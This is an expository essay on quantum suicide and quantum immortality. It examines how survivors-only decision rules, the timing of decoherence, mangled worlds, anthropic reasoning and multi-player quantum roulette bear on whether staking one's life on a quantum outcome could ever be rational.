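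Bruce assumes that the odds of winning the lottery are 1 in 100 million and that the chance of surviving a loss is 1%. Survivors who lost then outweigh survivors who won by a million to one. For winners to outweigh losers by a hundred to one, the chance of surviving a loss would have to be below one in ten billion. He doubts that anything people have built is that reliable.

### When the result is already fixed

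The rule also requires a branch in which the agent reaches its goal, and the agent's ignorance of a result doesn't guarantee that such a branch exists. *Quantum immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of guessing the tenth digit of π. The digit is the same in every branch, so a guess that has already been made is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them. Someone who hasn't checked may reasonably think they have a one in ten chance of being right, but that probability reflects their ignorance, not the weight of any branch.

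Suppose an agent stakes its life on a fact of this kind that has a one in a million chance of being favourable. If the fact is unfavourable, there is no branch in which the agent both survives and reaches its goal. If it survives in no branch at all, the rule gives no score. If it has any chance of surviving a failure, every survivor has a life worth 10. Averaging over the agent's uncertainty about the fact then gives (0.000001 × 100) + (0.999999 × 10), or just over 10. Reducing e doesn't help this time, because an unfavourable fact leaves no winning branch.

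Tegmark's condition seems to exclude any lottery draw that doesn't use a quantum source, but Bruce thinks an ordinary draw, unlike a digit of π, can differ between branches. Many lotteries pick their numbers with balls tumbling in a drum, a chaotic system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. Moving an electron slightly on the other side of the world would soon change where the balls are. Quantum events produce such differences all the time, so branches that begin with the same drum soon have different winning numbers. Bruce thinks the same is true of almost any honest source of random numbers.

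If he is right, someone who holds a ticket for a future draw probably has winning branches. The strategy doesn't help with goals that depend on settled facts, such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true or whether a ship sank where a treasure hunter is looking.

### Doubt about many worlds

The scheme's score of 100 assumes that many worlds is true. An agent that isn't sure can apply the survivors-only rule if there are many worlds and the standard rule if there is only one. Let c be its credence in many worlds, which is its degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ideal version of the base example, accepting scores:

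(c × 100) + ((1 − c) × 0.0001)

Declining scores 50.00005 on either theory. The scheme has the same score when c, the agent's credence in many worlds, is exactly one half, so it scores higher than declining only if the agent thinks many worlds more likely than not.

The agent would need a credence above 98% for a prize worth 51, but about 5% would be enough for a prize worth 1,000. The threshold also depends on the value of death, which the survivors-only rule was supposed to make irrelevant. If the prize is again worth 100, an agent that values death at −1,000 needs a credence above 95%.

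Few physicists had that much confidence when Tegmark wrote his paper. At the 1997 workshop where he presented it, many worlds received 8 of 48 votes in a poll on interpretations, while 18 went to "none of the above" or "undecided". Tegmark called the poll highly unscientific, and some people voted more than once.

Even certainty about many worlds isn't enough if the agent might survive a failure. With e at one in a thousand and c at 1, the scheme scores 10.1, and only about 11 even with a prize worth 1,000. The low threshold for large prizes applies only to an agent that is also sure of everything else in the ideal case.

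### The interval before the result takes effect

Tegmark required that the agent have no time to notice the result, so that no successor would know it was about to die. But an interval between the result and the death can cause a problem even if the successor doesn't know the result.

In an ordinary measurement, the branches separate long before anyone learns the result. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, estimate that decoherence in realistic equipment takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought, which is at least a billion billion times as long. Each branch therefore contains a copy of the observer, and the copies have identical experiences until they learn the result. Each can wonder which branch it is in, like the sleeper in an example by Vaidman, whom Sebens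 and Carroll credit with the idea.

They also argue that each copy should use the branch weights as its probabilities. Their principle is that an observer's credence about which copy it is shouldn't depend on events elsewhere that neither affect the copies nor create new ones. Suppose two displays record the same measurement, whose two outcomes have equal amplitudes. In one branch the displays show a heart and a club, and in the other a diamond and a spade. Rewiring the second display would pair the heart with the spade and the diamond with the club.

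Rewiring the second display shouldn't affect the observer's credence that the first shows a heart, so the heart branch has the same probability in both arrangements. By the same reasoning, the spade has the same probability in both arrangements. But the spade is in the diamond branch before the rewiring and in the heart branch after it. The two branches are therefore equally probable, so each has probability 1/2. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and derive the Born rule.

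In the base example, then, each copy of the agent should assign a probability of 0.999999 to being in a branch where it has missed the goal and is about to die. Unlike the original agent, a copy can't say that its experience is certain to continue somewhere, because if it is in a fatal branch it has no successors. Each copy therefore faces the ordinary risk of death in a single world, which O'Brien agrees nobody should ignore.

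*Killer Collapse* (Sebens 2015), a paper on theories in which rare collapses destroy whole branches, argues that the copies don't have to last long enough to think about their situation, because a survivor can work out afterwards what credence it should have had while the other copies existed. Sebens allows that expecting to survive has some plausibility if death is immediate in every branch but one, but none if there is any delay.

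Sebens and Carroll also consider what this means for an agent choosing beforehand. Their example is a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 if an even-chance measurement reads down. During the interval, every copy assigns the bet an expected profit of $5 and wishes the original had accepted it, so it seems reasonable for the original to accept. By the same argument, an agent should decline quantum suicide, since every copy that prefers an ordinary life to death would wish the agent had declined. They admit that the argument needs a principle linking present choices to later preferences, and that it works only if each copy cares just about its own branch.

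A defender can retreat to a case in which death is instantaneous, so that there is no interval. Sebens and Carroll argue that ordinary weighting is right for any interval, however short, so it would be very odd if a different choice became right when the length reached zero. Vaidman reasoned similarly in 2001 that the probability rule is harder to establish when death is instantaneous, but that it is natural to apply the rule there once it is justified everywhere else. These arguments rely on continuity and are not proofs. Someone who thinks that what matters is whether a doomed successor exists can accept a sudden change at zero.

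*Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) argues that the attempt to base probability on the copies' ignorance will probably fail. If it is right, believers in many worlds lose one justification for treating weights as probabilities, but this doesn't help the survivors-only agent, whose rule also uses weights.

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien calls the delay a powerful objection but questions whether there is always a definite interval. He imagines that vacuum decay began five billion light years away and is about to reach us. If branching is global, happening everywhere at once, we have been in a doomed branch for a very long time without knowing it. If it is local, spreading outwards no faster than light, it reaches us together with the decay, so we spend no time unknowingly in a doomed branch. Physics doesn't clearly favour either picture.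 Sebens and Carroll, like Vaidman, adopt the global picture, but they say the theory doesn't uniquely define how branches divide. Wallace prefers a version of the local picture.

If branching is local, O'Brien's example escapes the objection, but it describes a danger in which no one's survival depends on a goal. The strategy needs a physical process that registers whether the agent has reached its goal and then affects the agent. Traces of the result will normally reach the agent's surroundings and body before that effect does. Sebens and Carroll note that even when someone looks directly at a quantum system, their eyes decohere almost as fast as a laboratory instrument would. In vacuum decay, there may never be anyone who is in a doomed branch without knowing it, but vacuum decay doesn't give an agent a way to obtain anything.

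### David Lewis's fear of decline

If the rule applies to a planned gamble, it should also apply to illness, accidents and old age. David Lewis drew this conclusion in his 2001 lecture and found it frightening. An agent that always expects to survive has no reason to expect to survive in good health. Bruce quotes Lewis as predicting "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" and comparing this to the fate of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but can't die.

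This worry arises only if one accepts the survivors-only premise. Suppose that over some period late in life, the branches in which a person stays healthy have a weight of 0.001, those in which the person survives in poor health have 0.099, and those in which the person dies have 0.9. On the ordinary reading of the weights, which Papineau defends, the person has a 9.9% chance of surviving in poor health. Renormalising over the surviving branches raises that to 99%. The physical situation is the same in both calculations, and the higher figure comes entirely from leaving out the deaths. Someone who believes in many worlds but rejects that step has no more reason to fear endless decline than someone who believes in a single world.

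Several people have argued that the fear is misplaced even if one accepts the premise. Deutsch said at a seminar that he wasn't afraid of branches in which he lived for a very long time, because in most of them medical advances would keep him reasonably healthy. Bruce finds this only partly reassuring, since it doesn't help someone in immediate danger.

Tegmark answered that consciousness usually fades gradually. He can't experience a branch in which he is absent, but he can experience one in which his thought and memory are diminishing, so the argument doesn't rule out his fading away. Wallace similarly argues that consciousness presumably depends on many neurons and has no single location in the brain, so it can dwindle until almost nothing remains.

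The survivors-only rule also requires a sharp division between branches that count and branches that don't. If Tegmark and Wallace are right, there may be no exact point at which a fading person stops being a successor. An agent that counts barely conscious successors in full gets a different score from one that leaves them out, and the rule doesn't specify which method is correct.

In the journal *Ratio* in 2012, the philosopher István Aranyosi accepted all of Lewis's assumptions for the sake of argument but still denied his conclusion. He thought two other futures were more likely. In one, the person never becomes very ill. In the other, the person lives for ever but is almost always unconscious, with extremely brief moments of awareness that leave no memories. Aranyosi didn't claim to know which of the two has more weight, only that together they have most of it. The first is more likely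 than surviving while gravely ill because a gravely ill person needs extraordinary luck at every moment, and each stroke of luck reduces the weight of the branch. Someone who never became ill avoids most of that reduction. Like Deutsch's answer, though, this is little comfort to a person who is already ill.

Lenart (2019) gives a different reply in *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty*, based on which future people count as the agent. Lenart combines Lewis's view that a person is made up of stages with Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, on which a later person is you only if nobody else continues you more closely. Lenart argues that this combination removes the miserable, endless futures from most agents' histories, so those agents almost certainly have nothing to worry about. A defender of the strategy can't easily use this reply, because the arguments for expecting to survive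 treated mental continuity as sufficient, however unlikely the branch, while Lenart's theory adds a test that some continuous successors fail.

### Do very small branches last?

The discussion so far has assumed that a branch of any weight, however small, can contain a normal observer. Decoherence never removes interference completely, and the remainder might matter when one branch has far less weight than another. The blog post *Is quantum immortality a real thing* (2025) credits Wallace with the point that leftover interference from likelier outcomes should swamp extremely unlikely ones and prevent them from forming branches. The post expresses doubt that this rules out quantum immortality entirely.

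The economist Robin Hanson developed a related idea called mangled worlds. He conjectures in *When Worlds Collide* that large branches disrupt small ones, so that observers in the small ones either die or fail to remember what they saw there. In *Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics* (2003), he modelled how branches would shrink until they crossed a threshold, below which no one could observe them reliably. Counting the branches above the threshold gives almost exactly the Born rule. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) points out that the small branches don't vanish, since the Schrödinger equation still holds. But a branch in which the agent is dead or has false memories is no use to the strategy.

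Hanson presented his assumptions as conjectures that physicists could check by analysing particular quantum systems. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) calls many of them highly dubious, especially the assumption that the threshold is the same everywhere.

Mangling wouldn't by itself rule out a one-in-a-million goal. Hanson's account is supposed to reproduce the results that experimenters record, which include million-to-one events if they make enough measurements. Mangling is a greater threat to quantum immortality, in which a person has to survive an endless series of dangers and the weight of the surviving branches keeps falling. If there is a threshold, those branches will eventually drop below it, and the decline that Lewis feared would not be endless.

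## Is surviving evidence for many worlds?

An agent that isn't sure of many worlds needs a minimum credence in it before the survivors-only rule favours the scheme. If surviving a gamble raises that credence, each survival makes the next gamble look better. A prize worth 51 required a credence above 98%. On the most generous view of the evidence, an agent that starts with a credence of one half would pass 98% after surviving six even gambles.

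### The calculation

Bayes' theorem gives the credence an agent should have after learning something, called the posterior. It depends on the agent's earlier credence, called the prior, and on the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that the rival theories gave to what the agent learned:

posterior for many worlds = (prior × likelihood under many worlds) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over both theories)

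Suppose the agent gives many worlds and collapse a prior of 1/2 each, then survives ten even gambles. Under collapse, the likelihood of surviving is 1/1024. If many worlds makes survival certain, its likelihood is 1:

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1024) = 1024/1025, or about 99.9%

But perhaps what the agent has learned is "I am the survivor", and this has a likelihood of 1/1024 on both theories:

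(1/2 × 1/1024) ÷ (1/2 × 1/1024 + 1/2 × 1/1024) = 1/2

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The dispute is over whether the likelihood under many worlds is 1 or 1/1024.

Tegmark takes the probability of observing survival, given many worlds, to be 1. He wrote that after ten survivals the experimenter will have ruled out collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 99.9%. This is the probability that the experimenter would have died by then if collapse were true. It is close to the probability of many worlds only because the prior is one half. An agent that initially gave many worlds one chance in a million would give it about 0.1% after ten survivals.

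Tegmark added that the experimenter could reach any level of confidence by continuing, but this assumes the set-up works as intended. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden fault makes it harmless, the posterior for many worlds is about 99.8% after ten rounds. It cannot exceed about 99.9% however many rounds follow, because the fault would explain any run of survivals even if collapse is true.

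### Why the survivor can't convince anyone else

Even on Tegmark's view, the survivor's colleague has learned nothing about many worlds. The colleague has successors in every branch, and in branches carrying 1,023/1,024 of the weight, they have watched the agent die. Seeing the agent alive therefore has a likelihood of 1/1,024 on either theory. If the colleague had given the fault one chance in 1,000 beforehand, it would now look slightly more likely than not. Tegmark compares the survivor to a physicist who gets an answer from a genie on the condition that they never tell anyone else.

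The disagreement is strange because the survivor and the onlooker can share every fact they know. Aumann's agreement theorem says, roughly, that people who start with the same priors, reason correctly and know each other's conclusions can't continue to disagree. In the LessWrong post *Real-Life Anthropic Weirdness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, calls this case the "main plausible exception" he knows of. One commenter there denied that it is an exception, arguing that the survivor has no privileged evidence because both people have seen that the agent is alive in this branch.

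Peter Lewis had also suggested that the many-minds interpretation couldn't be publicly tested if it gave the advice he attributed to it. Papineau found Lewis's argument for this "less than conclusive".

### Papineau's reply

Papineau rejected survival as evidence for many worlds in his 2004 answer to David Lewis. As O'Brien reports the argument, surviving is like any other measurement result. If I see spin up, many worlds guaranteed that some successor of mine would see it, but not that I would be that successor. Similarly, the survivor learns not just that there is a survivor but that it is the survivor, and many worlds makes this no more likely than collapse does.

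A harmless experiment shows why something like this must be right for ordinary results. Suppose an agent measures ten spins and records a particular sequence of ups and downs. Under many worlds, somebody was certain to get exactly this record, while under collapse the chance was 1/1024. If the only evidence were that somebody got this record, it would confirm many worlds as strongly as ten survivals would, and so would any other record of ten spins. Physicists could then have settled the interpretation of quantum mechanics with a short run of routine measurements, which they have not been able to do.

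O'Brien accepts this for harmless measurements. The agent could have found itself with another record, so it learns something by finding out which one it has. After a fatal gamble, he argues, there is nobody else it could have been. If there are no deep facts about personal identity, "I am the survivor" means only "the survivor is the survivor". A tautology is equally certain on every theory, so it is not evidence for any of them. The agent's remaining evidence is that there is a survivor, which does favour many worlds.

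### Counting the survivors

Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without asking who the survivor is. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and 200 of them each take one gamble with an even chance of death. In a single world, about 100 of them survive. With many worlds, half of the gamblers' total weight survives, equal to the weight of about 100 people. The effective probability of being one of these survivors is therefore about 100 in 10 billion on either theory, so finding that you are one is not evidence for either.

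By his numbers, if every survivor took their survival as support for many worlds, about 100 people would move towards the truth if many worlds is true, and about 100 would move away from it if collapse is true. Normally, an observation that occurs equally often whether or not a theory is true is not evidence for that theory.

Mallah allows one exception. You would have evidence for many worlds if you were the only observer who had ever existed, survived many gambles and then lived for a long time. We need a more explicit rule for reasoning about one's own existence to explain why other observers matter and why the survivor has to live so long.

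### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers mostly use one of two rules, whose names come from Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if it were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer should also treat its own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

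Both rules can sample moments of life instead of whole lives, which is convenient here because the agent is alive both before and after the gambles. In many worlds, each moment has to count in proportion to its branch's weight, or the rules will conflict with the Born rule from the start.

Take Mallah's lone observer first. It lives for one year, survives ten quick gambles and lives for one more year. Many worlds contains a year of life with weight 1, followed by a year with weight 1/1024. Under the self-sampling assumption, the likelihood of being at a moment after the gambles is:

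many worlds: (1/1024) ÷ (1 + 1/1024) = 1/1025

Under collapse, there is a survivor only with probability 1/1024, and in that case half of all the life there ever is comes after the gambles:

collapse: 1/1024 × 1/2 = 1/2048

So survival favours many worlds, but only by about two to one. The ratio is the total years lived in the lucky single world, two, divided by the average across the branches of many worlds, just over one. If the survivor lives for a million years instead, those figures become 1,000,001 and about 978, and the ratio rises to about 1,023, which is why Mallah's lone observer has to live for a long time.

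If the world also contains 10 billion people who don't gamble, they make up almost all the life on either theory, whatever happens to the agent. The total amount of life is then practically equal on both theories, so the agent's survival is almost no evidence for many worlds.

The self-indication assumption gives a simpler result because it multiplies each possibility by the amount of life in it, which cancels the totals we divided by. This leaves the expected amount of life that matches the agent's experience. For a survivor who lives one more year, that is 1/1024 of a year on both theories.

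| Posterior for many worlds after ten survivals, from a prior of 1/2 | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler among 10 billion people | 50% | 50% |
| A lone observer who lives one more year | 67% | 50% |
| A lone observer who lives a million more years | 99.9% | 50% |

Tegmark's posterior appears only in the last row, and only under one rule. A defender could also reach it in the first row by sampling only from the agent's own surviving successors. The self-sampling assumption doesn't specify which observers belong in the sample, which is a recognised weakness, but restricting the sample this narrowly needs a justification. If the sample includes other observers too, the survivor and the colleague both stay at one half, and the puzzling exception to Aumann's theorem disappears.

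The self-indication assumption is awkward too, because an agent that follows it must favour a theory of a larger universe before making any astronomical observations, merely because the theory predicts more observers. If the agent also counted each branch as a whole extra world, ignoring weight, it would take its survival as strong evidence for many worlds, but it would take the ten harmless readings as equally strong evidence.

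Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued over a similar point. One said that a very improbable event is evidence only for a universe large enough to contain such events, and that many worlds is just one kind of large universe. Another replied that how common such events are matters, not how many there are in total. The first commenter's objection is a problem for Tegmark even if his likelihood is right, because a single universe with enough distant copies of the agent would also be certain to contain a survivor.

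### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem bears on whether successors in different branches count as extra observers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin was fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings follow heads. The self-indication assumption leads to the thirder's answer.

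In 2007 Peter Lewis argued that believers in many worlds must be halfers. He compared waking without knowing the day to being in a branch after a measurement without knowing the result. Before a measurement with two equally likely results, a believer in many worlds gives each a credence of 1/2, although both will occur. Lewis concluded that Beauty should treat her two awakenings after tails as if a second coin toss chose between them. Tails would then bring no extra awakenings, so waking would not be evidence for tails.

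In *A thirder and an Everettian*, David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà replied that the two cases have different structures. After tails, Beauty wakes twice within one branch, and she should be certain of both awakenings. A measurement produces two branches with one result in each, and believers in many worlds divide their credence only between branches. Peter Lewis (2008) defended his argument in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà*, and Papineau and Durà-Vilà (2008) answered in *Reply to Lewis* that he was still wrong.

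If Papineau and Durà-Vilà are right, a believer in many worlds can count Beauty's second awakening in full while counting each branch only by its weight, so a thirder need not treat survival as evidence for many worlds. If Lewis is right, believers must be halfers, and they lose the usual reason for thinking that extra observers make a theory more likely.

### The fine-tuning parallel

O'Brien's main objection to Papineau is that his reply proves too much. It seems that almost any significant change to the constants of physics, such as the strengths of the basic forces, would have left a universe without life. Some philosophers and physicists explain why the constants permit life by proposing a multiverse in which they vary. If there are enough universes, some will permit life by chance, and we could only find ourselves in one of those.

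The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning accounts for the wrong fact. A multiverse makes it likely that *some* universe permits life, but no more likely that *this* one does, because the other universes have no effect on it. According to O'Brien, Papineau's reply has the same form, with "I am the survivor" in place of "this universe permits life". Anyone who accepts the reply should therefore accept White's objection and give up multiverse explanations of fine-tuning.

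Many believers in many worlds would be reluctant to do that. If quantum events in the early universe set the constants, different branches could have different constants, and many worlds would supply the variety the explanation needs. O'Brien cites remarks by Carroll, Wallace and Papineau himself suggesting that all three find such explanations viable, although Carroll also thinks the fine-tuning may turn out to be an illusion. White's objection remains controversial, so it is a risky basis for Papineau's reply.

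The agent existed before the gamble, whereas nobody existed before the constants took their values. The agent can therefore treat its own existence as background knowledge and ask how likely it then was to survive, which is 1/1024 on both theories. O'Brien considers this response and raises two difficulties. First, Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust defended White in 2007 by treating the existence of our universe as background knowledge in this way, so Papineau would have to explain why he may do it and they may not. Second, the response assumes that "I" picked out one future person all along, which fits the shared-history account but not the views of identity that Carroll and Papineau have favoured.

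This is a fair criticism of Papineau's argument as O'Brien reports it. But under the self-sampling assumption, the earlier existence of observers matters even without such a view of identity, because the assumption needs only descriptions of experiences, such as "remembers surviving ten gambles". Let X be the tiny chance that a universe permits life. In a single universe, the likelihood that anyone observes life-permitting constants is X. In a large enough multiverse, every observer sees them, so the likelihood is 1. The ratio of the second likelihood to the first is 1/X, which is enormous, because without the lucky constants there would have been no observers. In the gamble, billions of observers exist whether or not the agent is lucky, so the ratio is almost exactly 1.

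An agent can therefore count fine-tuning as evidence for a multiverse and still reject its own survival as evidence for many worlds. Mallah holds both views. This position implies that a lone, long-lived survivor would be right to become more confident in many worlds, which seems acceptable.

The self-indication assumption doesn't allow the same combination if the constants vary only between branches. The life-permitting branches then have a total weight of X, which is also the chance of life-permitting constants in a single world, so fine-tuning would be no evidence for many worlds either. O'Brien's package deal does hold for an agent that reasons this way.

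### Why aren't we much older?

There is also evidence against quantum immortality. If people's experience never ended, most of it would come after a normal lifespan, so a typical observer should be extraordinarily old. But we find ourselves at ordinary ages.

According to this argument, if quantum immortality is true, each of us should be surprised to find *ourselves* at an ordinary age. Quantum immortality still allows everyone to see others die at the usual ages, so the lack of 300-year-old neighbours doesn't count against it.

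Mallah compares observations made within a normal lifespan with those made later. Suppose everyone has 80 years of normal life, followed by 8,000 more at the same weight. The effective probability of being in the normal period is then 80 in 8,080, or about 1%. If the later period is infinite, the probability is zero. We find ourselves within a normal lifespan, so Mallah concludes that there is no infinite continuation, and that a very long one is unlikely.

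People sometimes object that the normal years would still exist, and anyone who reasoned this way during them would be wrong. Mallah agrees, but replies that such people would be a tiny share of all observers, so the reasoning would almost never fail.

The argument doesn't count against many worlds itself. If the weight of a person's surviving branches halves every year after 80, the later years add up to less than a year and a half of life at full weight, and only about 2% of the person's experience comes after 80. Some branches contain a 200-year-old, but their weight is negligible. The later years would make up most of a person's experience only if the survivors' weight returned to its original level after every death, which is how believers in quantum immortality treat it in practice.

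In a note that Mallah quotes, Tegmark agreed that if the argument for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet", which would severely discredit Everett's theory. He avoided this conclusion by arguing that consciousness fades gradually, as described earlier, so ageing lacks the abrupt transition his experiment requires.

But fading in one branch doesn't remove the branches where the person stays alert. The physicist Chad Orzel (2011), in *You Will Never Die*, points out that if he were immortal in some branch, he would expect the Tegmark there to report this fading. Everybody else in that branch would lose consciousness gradually, while Orzel survived through a chain of quantum coincidences. Biological processes aren't simple two-way measurements, but Orzel thinks they are made up of vast numbers of them. Mallah likewise told Tegmark that the fading makes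 no difference to the other branches. Branches where the person is fully conscious exist at every age, but their weight keeps shrinking, so the theory doesn't predict that we are all ancient. Tegmark could have appealed to this shrinking weight, but it also removes the reason to expect survival in his own experiment.

A defender of immortality can refuse to treat anyone's present moment as a random sample. Everyone who reaches 1,000 was once 40, so being 40 now would not be surprising even if you were going to reach 1,000. This reply has some force, since similar sampling arguments have led to conclusions that many people reject, such as that humanity will probably end fairly soon. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* examines a version of that puzzle for many worlds. This version depends on a principle of indifference, which the paper says looks plausible at first sight but conflicts with all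 the leading attempts to justify the Born rule. Mallah's argument avoids that conflict because it counts moments by branch weight. But it still needs some form of sampling, so it is strong evidence against immortality only for those who accept such sampling.

### One more gamble

Suppose the survivor is justified in its confidence in many worlds, perhaps because it is Mallah's lone observer or because physicists have confirmed the theory by some other means. Should it gamble again?

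Mallah answers that one more even gamble would halve the agent's measure, as if there were N people before it and N/2 afterwards. The standard rule gives a gamble the same score whether many worlds or collapse is true, so evidence that raises the agent's credence in many worlds doesn't change which gambles the agent should take under that rule.

The credence in many worlds matters only to an agent that already follows the survivors-only rule, and surviving doesn't support that rule. Having survived ten gambles also doesn't make the next one safer. It shows that the agent is in a branch where it survived ten measurements, and the eleventh will still split that branch in half.

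## What happens when groups or whole societies rely on surviving branches?

If several people each count only the branches in which they themselves survive, each can expect to gain from an arrangement that kills almost all of them in every branch.

### Sixteen players and one pot

In *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012), Jeff Kaufman describes a game for two strangers. Each puts the same sum into a pot, a quantum event determines which of them dies, and the survivor takes the pot. Christian Szegedy had proposed a 16-player version in the 2009 LessWrong post *Quantum Russian Roulette*. Each player pays in $50,000 and is assigned one of the 16 possible results of four quantum coin tosses. The player whose result comes up takes the $800,000, and the other 15 die. Szegedy stipulates that none of the players has a family or close friends, and asks what reason anyone could have not to play.

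Kaufman suggests comparing the game with one that is identical except that the losers live. In the table, an ordinary life is worth 50, a life with the pot 100, a life after losing the stake 40, and death 0.

| | Nobody plays | All play, losers die | All play, losers live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players alive in each branch | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Players' money in each branch | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
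| Total value of players' lives in each branch | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| Each player's score, standard rule | 50 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| Each player's score, survivors-only rule | 50 | 100 | 43.75 |

Under the survivors-only rule, all 16 players want to play the deadly game. Their scores add up to 1,600, but the players' lives in any one branch are worth only 100 in total. Each player also expects to hold the whole pot, so their expected holdings total $12.8 million, even though the game creates no wealth.

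The scores can't be added together because each player counts only the branch in which that player wins, and no two players win in the same branch. Under the standard rule, all the players average over the same 16 branches with the same weights, so their scores add up to 16 times 6.25, or 100, which is the total in each branch.

A defender can answer that the rule is meant to guide each agent's choices for its own sake, not to produce a total for the group. But then the agreement of all 16 players to the game is no evidence that it is good for them as a group.

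Kaufman argues that your choice between the two games should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost the money. He thinks the same confusion leads people to average rather than total utilitarianism. In each branch, the deadly game doubles the average value of the living players' lives, from 50 to 100, but cuts the total from 800 to 100.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, objected that "there is no term in the expected utility calculation" for the comforting thought that everyone survives in one of the worlds. Szegedy defended the game by saying that he gives a large negative value to dying in every branch. If a digit of π picked the winner, 15 players would die in every branch, whereas the quantum tosses leave each player alive in some branch. Szegedy can add such a term, but it only makes the quantum game better than the π game. It gives no reason to play at all,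 because refusing leaves every player alive in all 16 branches.

The prize is also worth less if many people play, because money is only useful when other people are producing things to buy. One reader of Szegedy's post imagined a whole society playing. With a population of 8 billion, one round would leave 500 million people alive in every branch, and eight rounds would leave about two. The reader suggested, very tentatively, that this could be why we have never heard from other civilisations.

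### When the losers learn the result first

Suppose all 16 players see the result and the losers die an hour later. Commenters discussed a similar case with two outcomes under *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a LessWrong reply to Szegedy.

Before the tosses, each player should assign a probability of 15/16 to learning that they have lost, since they will have living successors who learn this. But a player who is certain of surviving also expects to be alive the next day, which is inconsistent with that probability because everyone alive the next day will have learned that they won.

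Some defenders reply that a loser should expect an extraordinary rescue. Suppose that a rescue happens in one in a million of the losing branches, by weight, and leaves the player with a life worth 10. The answer now depends on when the player renormalises:

- **Once, over everyone alive the next day.** Winners have about 99.9985% of the surviving weight, so the game scores just under 100.
- **At each step.** The player has a 15/16 chance of losing and is then certain of a rescue. The game scores (1/16 × 100) + (15/16 × 10), or about 15.6.

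A player who renormalises once joins the game, but one who renormalises at each step refuses because ordinary life is worth 50. The step-by-step method seems closer to what defenders want, because it follows the player's experience as it unfolds. A player who renormalises once should be almost certain of learning that they have won, even though no loser has been harmed yet. A commenter said that steering someone away from the losing branches before there was any threat would take "a little too much advance planning".

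O'Brien avoids this problem by restricting his defence to cases without a delay. A delay also affects the group, because once the players know the result, 15 of the 16 in every branch have every reason to leave the game, and someone would have to enforce the agreement against them. If death is immediate, those 15 die before they can object, and the players' unanimous support for the game depends on that.

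### The view from outside

To everyone except the agent, the scheme looks like an ordinary gamble. In the base example, the agent dies in branches that carry 99.9999% of the total weight, and its relatives and colleagues live on in those branches. Anyone who depends on its work should prepare for its death as they would in a single world. The agent may sincerely tell them it is certain to survive, but this gives them no reason to expect to see it again.

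Alexey Turchin, who wrote *Quantum immortality* with James Miller, accepts part of this. He says in the comments that the scheme would be stupid for a mother who cares about her child, because it would leave the child alone in most worlds.

Another commenter there pointed out that agents who follow the rule would take every gamble that slightly improved their surviving lives, and would soon be dead in almost all branches by weight. Suppose a million such agents each take one gamble a year with a 50% chance of death. After 20 years, a typical branch contains about one of them. People should therefore almost never expect to meet a follower of the rule, even if they follow it themselves.

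As an objection to the rule, this assumes what it needs to prove, which is that the branches from which the followers have disappeared should count. The followers don't count those branches, so by their own standards they have lost nothing.

Turchin agreed with the commenter and called the rule a bad policy to recommend, because he would soon end up in an empty world. This worry is harder to dismiss, because he is alive in those empty worlds, and a follower of the rule counts the branches in which he survives. Turchin added that his weight falls quickly through ordinary branching anyway, but ordinary branching only divides the weight among living successors and leaves the total unchanged.

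People who follow this strategy can harm one another. For example, Ann and Ben are both selfish, and each has a life worth 50 points. Each can take a separate gamble with an even chance of death that makes life in the surviving branches worth one point more. For each of them, life without the other is worth 20 points less. If Ben gambles, he is dead in half the branches where Ann is alive, which lowers her average by 10 points.

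| | Ben refuses | Ben gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Ann refuses | Ann 50, Ben 50 | Ann 40, Ben 51 |
| Ann gambles | Ann 51, Ben 40 | Ann 41, Ben 41 |

Ann scores one point more by gambling, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So they both gamble and get 41 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the survivors-only rule produces it here without giving any value to the branches where Ann or Ben is dead.

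They could escape the dilemma by tying both lives to the same quantum result. Neither would then survive without the other, and both would score 51. Turchin mentions a proposal of this kind by Paul Almond, in which a whole civilisation gambles together so that nobody ends up in an empty world.

### The collider question

In September 2008, a mechanical failure shut down the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new particle accelerator near Geneva, for months. Some people had feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth, and they now suggested that nobody could ever observe it working. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many failures it would take before readers considered this explanation. He then asked whether, after 100 failures, they would support keeping the collider ready and firing it only after an event such as nuclear terrorism or a global economic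 crash.

Yudkowsky meant this as an exercise in probability and wasn't seriously worried about the collider. It later worked without incident, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*, Carroll had calculated before the launch that the collider was exceedingly unlikely to create a black hole that could swallow the Earth.

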